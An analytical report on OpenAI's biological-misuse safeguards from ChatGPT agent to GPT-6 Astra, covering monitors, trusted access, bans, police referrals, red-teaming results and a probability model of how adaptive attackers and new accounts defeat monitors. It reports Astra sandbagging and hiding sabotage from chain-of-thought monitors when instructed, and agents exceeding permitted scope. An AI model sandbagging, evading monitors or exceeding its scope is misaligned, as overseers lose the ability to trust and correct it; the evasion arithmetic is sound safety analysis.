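OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme for vetted researchers when it released the agent. The programme should reduce the harm from false alarms, but it also makes safety depend partly on OpenAI's customers. Anyone who took over a vetted account could get answers that are unavailable in the ordinary product, and OpenAI includes account takeover in its threat model as a weakness attackers might exploit. OpenAI considers the risk minimal because of its strict vetting. It made that judgment before the programme started, so there was no record of how well the vetting worked.

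Trusted access would also make reviewing harder in one respect, because an approved virologist may ask high-risk dual-use questions all day. Reviewers couldn't treat those questions as suspicious in themselves. They would presumably have to look for weapons content or for work unrelated to the project that OpenAI approved.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, an article from the following year, describes controlled access programmes at OpenAI with fewer automated restrictions and additional oversight, but doesn't explain what the oversight involves.

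### OpenAI's case for releasing the agent

OpenAI sets out its argument in the agent's system card, which summarises a longer internal Safeguards Report. It withholds the full report partly because some details could help attackers. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to conclude that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The argument rests on three claims:

- Robustness: users cannot cause severe harm through the pathways in the threat model, because the agent's training and the two monitors stop them.
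- Enforcement: if harmful help gets through anyway, automated and human detection will let OpenAI respond before the misuse leads to severe harm.
- Access control: security measures reduce the chance that an attacker steals a version of the model without refusal training.

The third claim concerns theft, though it is easy to confuse with trusted access. Someone who stole such a model could run it without OpenAI's monitors or reviewers, so the other two claims are of little use if this one fails.

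Enforcement is meant to catch what the monitors miss, but both could fail together. The automated part of enforcement uses the monitors' taxonomy, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it also uses the same models. An answer the monitors wrongly classify as harmless might therefore never reach a reviewer. The best counterargument is that attackers usually trigger flags while learning to evade the monitors, as the UK institute's testers did. Those flags give OpenAI a good chance of noticing someone who is developing a jailbreak, but they don't help much against someone who receives a finished one.

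OpenAI acknowledges several remaining risks and explains why it considers each acceptable:

| Remaining risk | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers a new universal jailbreak after release | Discovery is hard, OpenAI may ban or report people who seek dangerous content, and it expects to find and fix publicly discovered jailbreaks |
| Experts disagree about what the policy should forbid, and some high-risk content gets through | The policy is conservative, so refusing too much is more likely |
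| A user collects harmful information in small pieces, including across sessions | Novices gained no significant uplift in OpenAI's quiz study |
| Forbidden information briefly appears in the agent's visible steps or reasoning summaries | It is unlikely to be detailed and actionable enough to cause harm |
| Trusted access fails because of weak vetting or weak security at a customer | Access conditions are strict, and vetting covers biosafety and security |

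OpenAI's answer on new jailbreaks mostly concerns those that become public, but a serious attacker would have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. Against secret jailbreaks, OpenAI has to rely on the difficulty of finding them and on its own detection.

OpenAI's answer to the concern that users could collect information in small pieces is weaker, because the quizzes were so short. Human review would be a more natural source of evidence, since a reviewer who can read an account's history is well placed to notice this pattern. But the two-day enforcement test was too short to include anyone who spread their questions over several weeks.

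### Praise from NTI and doubts from AI Lab Watch

Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls the safeguards an "industry-leading example". She praises OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger and for treating safety as requiring continued monitoring after release. She thinks "the real test" will be how the protections perform in practice. Her open questions include how well they resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers and, "perhaps most critically", how quickly it can detect and stop malicious users.

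AI Lab Watch, which had called the safeguards "load-bearing", is less convinced by OpenAI's argument that they suffice. The blog says the argument's "shakiest assumption" is that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. It also doubts that bans will work, because it expects offenders to "just use multiple accounts". Since OpenAI patched the vulnerabilities that testers found, the blog says it is unclear how hard others are to find now.

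AI Lab Watch's other main complaint is about security. The framework requires High models to meet a set security standard, but OpenAI never explicitly said it had met it. The system card lists general measures, such as access control and limits on data leaving OpenAI's systems, but doesn't report how well they work. AI Lab Watch calls this passage "vacuous" and adds that the standard is so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

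Even so, the blog rates OpenAI's work on the agent as similar to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than that of all other AI companies. It also considers misuse by customers less worrying than stolen models or AI systems with harmful goals of their own. Like Teran, AI Lab Watch thinks OpenAI did well by industry standards, but it applies a harder test by judging whether OpenAI's argument that its safeguards suffice holds up.

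Its objection to bans is probably too sweeping, since opening new accounts takes effort and may create links that OpenAI can detect. But OpenAI has published no evidence on how often it keeps banned users out, and in the best-known case it failed to do so.

### A banned user who came back

In June 2025, a month before the agent's release, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that several human reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The leaders closed the account instead. The user opened another account and kept using ChatGPT, then killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

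The case involved the same kinds of safeguard, although it had nothing to do with biology. The automated tools found the account and the reviewers recognised the danger, but the ban failed to keep the user out and nobody warned the police. Harrison Dupré adds that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged users to open new accounts after a deactivation. The case gives some support to AI Lab Watch's doubt about multiple accounts, but it can't show how often bans fail.

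OpenAI rarely contacted the police at the time, usually in about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff discussed around ten cases to set criteria for referrals. Investigators wanted to refer many more cases to the police, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI has pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, which is a legitimate concern, particularly if many flags are false alarms.

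According to Mint, OpenAI says it has since strengthened its procedures and would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it appeared today. The French news article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the police.

### Bans without police reports

The best public evidence on biology comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s July 2026 report about hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons or poisons. The Decoder writes that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release in August 2025, including guides they thought a high school biology student could follow. Outside experts found some of the answers alarmingly accurate, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish summary of the *Journal*'s report. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none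 of the users to the authorities.

Mediafax's Romanian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting describes a user who received detailed instructions for making a poison and mentioned killing his parents. OpenAI banned him without alerting the police. Mediafax also reports that it was unclear whether people seeking such instructions from chatbots wanted to make weapons or were testing what the chatbots would do.

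These cases are weaker evidence about the biology monitors than they may seem. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Journal most of the queries concerned poisons, and the high-risk category in OpenAI's published taxonomy covers only self-replicating agents. But some of the answers did concern pathogens, so the safeguards apparently either missed or allowed them. People at OpenAI later found and banned the users, which is consistent with the enforcement claim. The summaries don't include how long this took, so it's unclear whether the bans would have come in time to stop a serious attacker.

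According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI explained that it contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. This standard is awkward for biological weapons because the review is meant to catch people early, and if an attack takes months to prepare, someone caught early poses no imminent danger. OpenAI may then ban the person without telling anyone, leaving them free to try another company's chatbot. In its April post, however, OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, since users may not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack.

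US law generally leaves the decision to the companies. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report biological and chemical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to DonanımHaber.

OpenAI now appears to contact the police much more often. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That pace would mean at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any referrals involved biology. The rise could reflect a lower threshold for referral, better detection or more dangerous users.

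### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed about its reviews

OpenAI hasn't published the size of its review queue for biology, the number of reviewers, or the usual time between a flag and a decision, so outsiders can't compare the speed of review with the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks an attack would take. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how many accounts it has banned over biology or how many of those users came back.

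The reviewers' accuracy is also unknown. They could dismiss a dangerous user or ban a harmless one. OpenAI could estimate how often each mistake happens by adding test accounts to the queue, some imitating patient attackers and others imitating ordinary virologists, without telling the reviewers which were which. If it has done this, it hasn't published the results.

Wrongful bans do more harm than wrongful blocks. A scientist can rephrase her question if the monitor blocks the answer, but losing her account may also cut her off from her earlier work. OpenAI lets users appeal, but doesn't report how many appeals over biology it receives or how many succeed. Those figures would still leave out people who never appeal.

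OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for some kinds of enforcement but has no comparable figures for biology. For January to June 2026, it lists 126,597 child safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and 28 emergency government requests for user data. US law requires online services to report child abuse material they find, which may explain why the child safety figure exists.

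More information may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report. Bot Mutiny reports that the report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Updates will follow every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Neither article mentions separate figures for biological threats.

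## The biology monitors from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and used the agent's two monitors to check all traffic to its reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and chemistry and offered through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

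### Finding one user behind a developer's account

When someone asks ChatGPT a dangerous question, OpenAI can see which account it came from. In the API, the account belongs to a developer, who may be passing on questions from thousands of people. Banning the developer would cut off all of them, but doing nothing would let the dangerous user keep asking.

To tell an app's users apart, OpenAI introduced an API field called safety_identifier, in which the developer gives each end user a label. Suppose a biology study app has 50,000 students and the monitors flag 30 of its requests in a week. With labels, OpenAI can tell whether one student sent all 30 or 30 students each had a single false alarm.

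If a developer uses the field and OpenAI detects malicious use, OpenAI starts its automated and human review process. It may hold back outputs to a flagged user until the monitors clear them. In other cases it runs the monitors while the model is writing and interrupts the output if they find something dangerous. It can also ban an end user by rejecting all their future requests.

The field's reliability depends on the developer who fills it in. A careless developer might let a banned student sign up again under a new label, and a malicious one could invent a label for every request. OpenAI looks for signs that developers are trying to get around the safeguards, and can suspend them or ask for identity or payment details. It recommends the field to developers whose traffic contains repeated harmful requests, and may revoke their access if they refuse, but it doesn't require the field from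 everyone.

Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no copy of the model's outputs. OpenAI still screens these outputs for dangerous biology and can act on what it finds. But a human reviewer would presumably have little history to read, which would make it harder to notice someone who spreads their questions over several weeks.

### Old monitor scores and new red teaming

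OpenAI did not retest the monitors for GPT-5 because it used the same monitor models as for ChatGPT agent. It reprinted the agent's scores, including the recall of 83.8%. This is reasonable only if GPT-5's unsafe answers resemble the examples in the old test. They may not, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give more "safe completions", which answer a risky question in general terms instead of refusing it. Such answers probably fall near the line between low-risk and high-risk dual use more often than refusals do.

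OpenAI did run new human tests, and several of them included the monitors:

| Testers | Effort | What they found | What the monitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with doctorates in biology, using the API | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with information OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons | Would have blocked all 3 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over a week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible attack on the whole system | The possible attack got past them, but with much worse answers |
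| Participants on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, using six kinds of jailbreak | Would have blocked 58 of a sample of 60 |

FAR.AI reported in its newsletter that it had got past every real-time safeguard. OpenAI's account adds that the attack badly degraded the answers, so it would have been less useful to an attacker than the newsletter alone suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak also evaded every layer, and it is more worrying because OpenAI doesn't report a similar loss of quality.

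In the Gray Swan test, OpenAI checked ten reports from each of the six kinds of jailbreak. The monitor let two of the 60 through, but OpenAI attributes those to mistakes by its own grader, so by its count the monitor caught all of the other 58. If those 58 cases were independent, we could conclude only that the monitor misses less than about 5% of such cases. Because they came from six kinds of jailbreak, we can conclude even less about how well it would catch a seventh kind.

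The safeguards also blocked the Gray Swan participants once every four messages on average. This figure is more useful for judging enforcement than most of OpenAI's monitor figures, because the participants were being blocked as they worked.

GPT-5's own answers improved less clearly. When red teamers compared harmful conversations with gpt-5-thinking and o3, they judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on the two sets of prompts it had used for ChatGPT agent. On the prompts from expert red teamers, the model answered safely 92.1% of the time, up from the agent's 87.9%. On the filtered production prompts, the rate was 95.7%, down from the agent's 96.9%.

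### What OpenAI published about later models

OpenAI kept treating its main reasoning models as High in biology but published less about the monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for biology safeguards and gives no scores for the monitors. It covers cybersecurity safeguards at length, including a two-tier monitor with the same basic design as the biology one.

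For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes its biology tests in a few sentences without numbers. Persistent expert red teamers could jailbreak the model itself. The safety reasoning classifier, apparently the second-tier monitor, identified "the relevant high-priority jailbreaks", and the final system blocked every severe jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

This tells us less than a recall figure would. OpenAI used the findings to check its safeguards before launch, so it could have kept improving them until they blocked everything on the list. The result would be 100% however many other jailbreaks existed. A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards gives some reason for caution. The UK AI Security Institute developed it in six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious cyber question OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed the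 safeguards afterwards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The biology monitor uses a different policy, so it may not have had the same weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces a new kind of classifier, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI combined that classifier with the older monitors.

| Model | Date | Biology safeguards | Reported testing |
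|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The agent's two tiers, extended to the API | The agent's recall, precision and F1, plus new red teaming |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | As for GPT-5 | No figures for the biology monitors |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | A safety reasoning classifier among the safeguards for High models | Red teaming described in words, with no biology recall |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Activation classifiers added for two of three models | More than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks |
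| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Activation classifiers, two tiers and a stricter setting for risky users | New refusal scores and a test of both tiers together |

The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 therefore omit the recall and precision that OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent and repeated for GPT-5. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced StrongReject, the jailbreak collection it had used for deep research and o3, with a harder test in which attackers adapt over several turns. The new test is better, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

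### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-5

In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High capability in biology after all. It explained this in an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model with similar biology scores, which it also rated below High.

The main evidence was a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available partway through. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. A broader analysis estimated that language models made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

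OpenAI calls this "compelling evidence" that GPT-5 was below High. The trial tests the framework's definition much more directly than a written quiz would, and its main result shows no sign of a large benefit. But the interval includes the possibility that the model more than doubles a novice's chances, and OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear whether that would be "meaningful" help. OpenAI still treats its later, more capable models as High.

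The framework requires safeguards only for models classified as High or above. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 mini received its full safety training, including for biology, but doesn't mention the two monitors for that model. Reclassifying a model below High could therefore reduce its protection even if its refusals stay the same.

In May 2026, OpenAI treated one of its faster Instant models, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High for the first time and extended High safeguards to it. In August, it replaced that model in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6, which it also treats as High and protects with the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

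### Watching the model before it finishes a sentence

GPT-5.6 came in three versions. Sol was the most capable, Terra was cheaper, and Luna was the fastest. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and chemistry but used activation classifiers only on Sol and Terra.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes and produces text. A classifier can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to come before harmful content. If it detects such a pattern while the model is answering, the system pauses sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

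This partly addresses a weakness in ChatGPT agent, whose users might briefly see forbidden information before the monitor blocked the final answer. It also makes some false alarms less disruptive. If the second check correctly clears a harmless answer, the user has a short delay instead of losing the whole answer, so OpenAI can make the activation classifier quite sensitive.

Activation classifiers may also catch some disguised answers that a monitor reading only the text would miss. OpenAI has to train and adjust them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It uses them for "higher risk use cases", a term it doesn't define.

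OpenAI says GPT-5.6 also has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These are meant to catch someone collecting dangerous information in small pieces, a risk OpenAI had earlier dismissed on weak evidence.

OpenAI was already relying on monitors outside the model for ChatGPT agent, so NeuralTrust, a security company, overstates the change when it describes GPT-5.6 as moving OpenAI's safety argument from the model to the protections around it. The main external biology test doesn't help to judge the new protections. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI had switched off its biology filters so that the testers could measure what the model could do.

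### How often Astra refuses by itself

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It rates the model Critical in cybersecurity but treats it as High in biology and chemistry. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High when refusals were counted as successes. It scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical.

OpenAI measured how Astra handled biology requests without the monitors:

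| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign requests not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra gave an unsafe response to 0.2% of the severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use requests, the rate fell from 8.9% to 3%. But refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, which is fair in absolute terms, and Astra still refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5.

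OpenAI also tested the models on jailbreaks written by other AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those in the high-risk biology category and 10.3% in the severe category, while Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2%. The size of the gap is misleading because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to score badly.

Astra's average of 97.3% is still impressive because half of the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI had not used to train it. Even if Astra refused every high-risk prompt from the familiar half, it must have refused at least 94.6% of those from the unfamiliar half. The test's prompts were fixed in advance, unlike those in OpenAI's separate multi-attempt test.

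### Separate training and a stricter setting

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Separate training should help where both would otherwise have learned from the same incomplete examples. It can't do much about gaps in the policy they both apply, or about disguised requests that mislead language models in general. OpenAI doesn't report how much separate training reduced the failures they share.

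OpenAI can also switch on a stricter refusal boundary in Astra for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Astra then gives only safe, limited answers to a wider range of dual-use questions. It scored 0.977 for safe completions under this setting, but this isn't directly comparable with its ordinary dual-use score of 0.970, because the stricter setting rules out more kinds of help.

The setting gives OpenAI a response between doing nothing and closing an account. A user under suspicion can keep asking about ordinary biology but gets less help with laboratory work. But a virologist who sets off a few false alarms could also end up with a less useful model. OpenAI published no rate of unnecessary refusals for this setting.

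OpenAI may also add monitoring, block more of the user's requests, restrict access to advanced biology or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. In more serious cases, it may still suspend or ban accounts. Its trusted access programme for biology is for organisations, whereas individuals can also apply to the one for cybersecurity. This difference supports the earlier complaint from a Codex user that independent researchers struggle to get access.

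### Changes to Astra's biology monitors

Astra's monitors still work in two tiers, but the first tier now uses two kinds of topical classifier. One reads activations, and the other is an updated version of OpenAI's older classifiers. If either flags a message, the system passes it to the reasoning monitor.

This reduces the risk that the reasoning monitor never examines a dangerous message. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant messages independently, both would miss 0.16%. Some overlap in their misses is likely, but probably less than between two classifiers that use the same kind of data. Using both also sends more harmless messages to the second tier, which takes more computing power.

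The restrictions now clearly extend beyond living agents. For ChatGPT agent, the high-risk category in OpenAI's published taxonomy covered only self-replicating biological agents. For Astra, OpenAI says it also restricts some help with toxins and with scaling up restricted processes. This is relevant to the poison requests the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026. But OpenAI still focuses its capability tests on biology, and the refusal scores above also cover biology, so they don't show how well Astra handles chemistry.

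OpenAI tested the two tiers together on a new set of difficult examples. The set included borderline production traffic, conversations supplied by its investigations team that the team wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI hadn't seen in real use. This improves on the ChatGPT agent tests, which scored each tier on different material, because it shows what happens when the first tier fails to pass something on.

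OpenAI describes the performance of Astra's reasoning monitor as comparable to that of GPT-5.5's. The GPT-5.5 card gives no recall figure for biology, so this description can't be used to compare Astra with the earlier figures. OpenAI also used different kinds of test sets for o3, ChatGPT agent and Astra, so the published results can't show a trend.

An outside test gives a better comparison between two recent systems. SecureBio used BioTIER, its benchmark for safeguards, on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with safeguards switched on:

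| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests SecureBio thought a system should refuse, and it did | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. It still didn't refuse 17.1% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, a much weaker result than OpenAI's own score of 0.998 for severe requests. The two organisations probably have different standards for what should be refused, and SecureBio has noted that answers counted as non-refusals vary widely in risk.

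Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks, and they were given more information than ordinary users get about why the system had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked content the policy forbids, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak reduced the model's abilities. This approach is a sensible way to find the most dangerous attacks, but it can miss narrower ones that help with a single step.

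OpenAI is willing to accept some narrow failures because it still assumes an attacker would need repeated help across many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder the attacker enough to make the project impractical.

### Monitoring the user and monitoring the model

Astra also has a separate monitor for misalignment, meaning that the model acts outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The biology monitors look for misuse, where the danger comes from what the user wants. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also lists protections against misuse separately from monitoring for unauthorised activity.

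| | Misuse monitor | Misalignment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Dangerous biological, chemical or cyber help | Actions the user didn't authorise |
| What it examines | Messages in the conversation and, in its activation classifiers, the model's activations | The chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs |
| What it can do | Block an answer | Pause or end a conversation |

If a user asks Astra for help with a weapon and Astra provides it, the misalignment monitor might not flag the answer, because the model did what the user asked. The misuse monitor should block the answer. The misalignment monitor also runs alongside the agent's work, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

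The distinction matters because Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 93% of samples Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing any reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than Sol at hiding sabotage from monitors that saw only its chain of thought. Monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage when OpenAI set them to be highly sensitive.

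None of this shows that the biology monitors have become weaker. OpenAI describes them as examining messages and activations, and mentions the chain of thought only for the misalignment monitor. If that description is complete, Astra's less revealing reasoning doesn't affect them directly. A dangerous answer also has to reach the user to be useful, so the monitors can still check it at that point.

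OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows an ability rather than a tendency. But if a model did this without being told to, the tests that decide how much protection it needs might underestimate its biology skills, and OpenAI might apply safeguards that were too weak. For Astra's Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version that refused less often, but that wouldn't rule out deliberate mistakes.

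### Cheaper models and always-on agents

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treats both as High in biology and chemistry but gives them the safeguards it used for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna rather than Astra's. Since GPT-5.6 Luna had no activation classifiers, GPT-6 Luna presumably has none.

GPT-6 Luna is also easier to jailbreak. It refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set and 73% of the severe ones, while Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2%. Luna's second-tier monitor therefore probably has more unsafe answers to catch from people using such attacks, and fewer other layers to help. Luna is less capable than Astra but still scored above two of OpenAI's four indicative thresholds for High, so an attacker might prefer a slightly weaker model that is easier to jailbreak.

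A week later, OpenAI released dots, agents powered by Astra that stay active and take on work without waiting for each instruction. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can contact its user by email or text message, and often hands tasks to other agents. Much more work can therefore happen between user messages than in an ordinary chat.

Dots use the same misuse monitors as Astra. OpenAI checked that the monitors behaved similarly in dots and in Codex, its coding agent, but the published comparison covers only cybersecurity, where the system blocked 87.5% of high-risk activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

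That result is reassuring about basic compatibility, but it doesn't show how the biology monitors handle a project that a dot pursues for weeks. At least one other safety problem became more common over longer sequences of work. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between a dot's first and last assignments from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for going beyond their permitted scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Those were moderate breaches in office work, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. OpenAI reports no equivalent test for biology.

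## What a recall figure says about attackers who adapt

Recall is an average over attacks that people have already made. The 98.7% for o3's monitor and the 83.8% for ChatGPT agent's both come from fixed collections of examples, where every example counts equally and nobody adapts after being blocked. An adaptive attacker needs only one method that works and can then reuse it. A monitor can therefore catch nearly everything in its test set and still be vulnerable to several universal jailbreaks.

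### An average can hide a weak point

Red teamers use many methods, and a monitor may catch some of them more reliably than others. If method i accounts for a share wᵢ of the test conversations, and the monitor catches a fraction rᵢ of those, then:

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

An attacker who can choose a method cares only about the smallest rᵢ. The breakdown below is invented, but it gives the same total as OpenAI's test of o3's monitor, 305 catches out of 309:

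| Method | Conversations | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| B | 125 | 125 | 100% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 309 | 305 | 98.7% |

Someone who finds method C gets past this monitor every time. The same monitor's recall would have been 75% if the testers had used method C in 100 conversations instead of 4, and 100% if none of them had thought of it. The four real misses may have had nothing in common, but recall would be 98.7% whether or not they shared a method. A monitor can catch most attempts and still miss one method every time, which is also why the UK AI Security Institute could find seven universal attacks on safeguards that stopped most of what ordinary testers tried.

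A developer can give known weak points more weight by adding past misses to the test set, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, but the test still covers only methods that somebody has already found. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity safeguards, jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer produced a working exploit on its benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it had to add mitigations.

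### Fifty tries at a 1.3% miss rate

Even without a weak point like method C, persistence helps an attacker. The o3 monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations, a miss rate m of about 1.3%. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one miss in n tries is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For 50 tries, this is 1 − (1 − 4/309)⁵⁰, or about 48%.

| Tries | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
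| 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 200 | 93% |

The 48% is very uncertain because the test was small. The 95% confidence interval given earlier puts the chance over 50 tries between about 16% and 81%.

Each "try" is also harder than sending a message, because it counts only once the model has given dangerous help. At the testers' pace, 50 such conversations would take about 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Someone who already had a jailbreak that reliably got past the model's refusals could go much faster.

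### Why the tries aren't independent

The formula treats every try as a fresh draw, which is wrong in two ways that push the answer in opposite directions.

Similar attempts tend to fail together. If someone sends the same prompt 50 times and the monitor always reaches the same verdict, the chance of getting past it stays at 1.3%. If the 50 attempts consist of ten ideas, each in five wordings that the monitor treats alike, the chance is the same as for ten independent attempts, about 12%.

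Attackers who learn from being blocked are more likely to succeed, because each block reveals a little about what the monitor flags. Suppose the miss rate starts at 1.3%, and after 25 blocks an attacker has learned enough to raise it to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is then about 80%. If the attacker discovers something like method C, the miss rate jumps to 100%.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for the security of AI agents, reports that attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn but 8.3–19.0% over 15 adaptive rounds.

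Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the attacker. A novice may reword the same question until they give up, while an experienced red teamer will look for a pattern in what gets blocked. Recall on a fixed set is therefore a better guide to the novice's chances than to the red teamer's, unless someone gives the novice a ready-made jailbreak.

### How bans change the odds

So far the attacker can keep trying forever. In practice, a block may lead to a ban. Let b be the chance that OpenAI bans the account after a blocked try and before the next one. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

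- The monitor misses it, with probability m.
- The monitor blocks it and OpenAI bans the account, with probability (1 − m)b.
- The monitor blocks it and the attacker can try again, with probability (1 − m)(1 − b).

The chance P of getting one success before a ban satisfies P = m + (1 − m)(1 − b)P, because after a block without a ban the attacker is back where they started. Solving for P gives:

P = m / (m + (1 − m)b)

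| Chance of a ban after each block (b) | Chance of one success first | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 44 |
| 10% | 12% | 9 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2 |
| 100% | 1.3% | 1 |

Bans matter about as much as the monitor's accuracy. If the chance of a ban, b, is 10%, either halving the miss rate, m, or doubling b would cut the attacker's chance of success from about 12% to 6%. OpenAI has published an estimate of m for o3's monitor but no estimate of b for any product.

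The attacker's chance depends mainly on roughly how many blocks an account can get before OpenAI bans it, and the exact rule for bans makes little difference. If OpenAI ignored nine blocks and always banned the account at the tenth, the chance would again be about 12%.

That number can't be very small without hurting scientists. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the biologist in the earlier example was blocked about once a month. A rule that closed every account at its tenth block would ban her within a year. OpenAI needs reviewers to ban attackers quickly and dismiss flags like hers, so that b is high for attackers and close to zero for everyone else. Its two-day enforcement test can't show whether b is high for patient attackers.

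Bans also have to arrive in time. If someone makes 20 tries in one evening and a reviewer reads the case the next morning, b is effectively zero for those tries. If the tries are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is then about 23%.

In the red teaming of GPT-5, participants on Gray Swan's platform hit a block every four messages on average. If 10% of blocks led to a ban, a user blocked that often would lose their account after about 40 messages, which is enough for an hour or two of experimenting but not for a project that lasts months.

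### New accounts and long projects

A banned attacker may simply open another account. If they have k accounts in total and start afresh with each, their chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ:

| Accounts | b = 10% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 46% | 12% |
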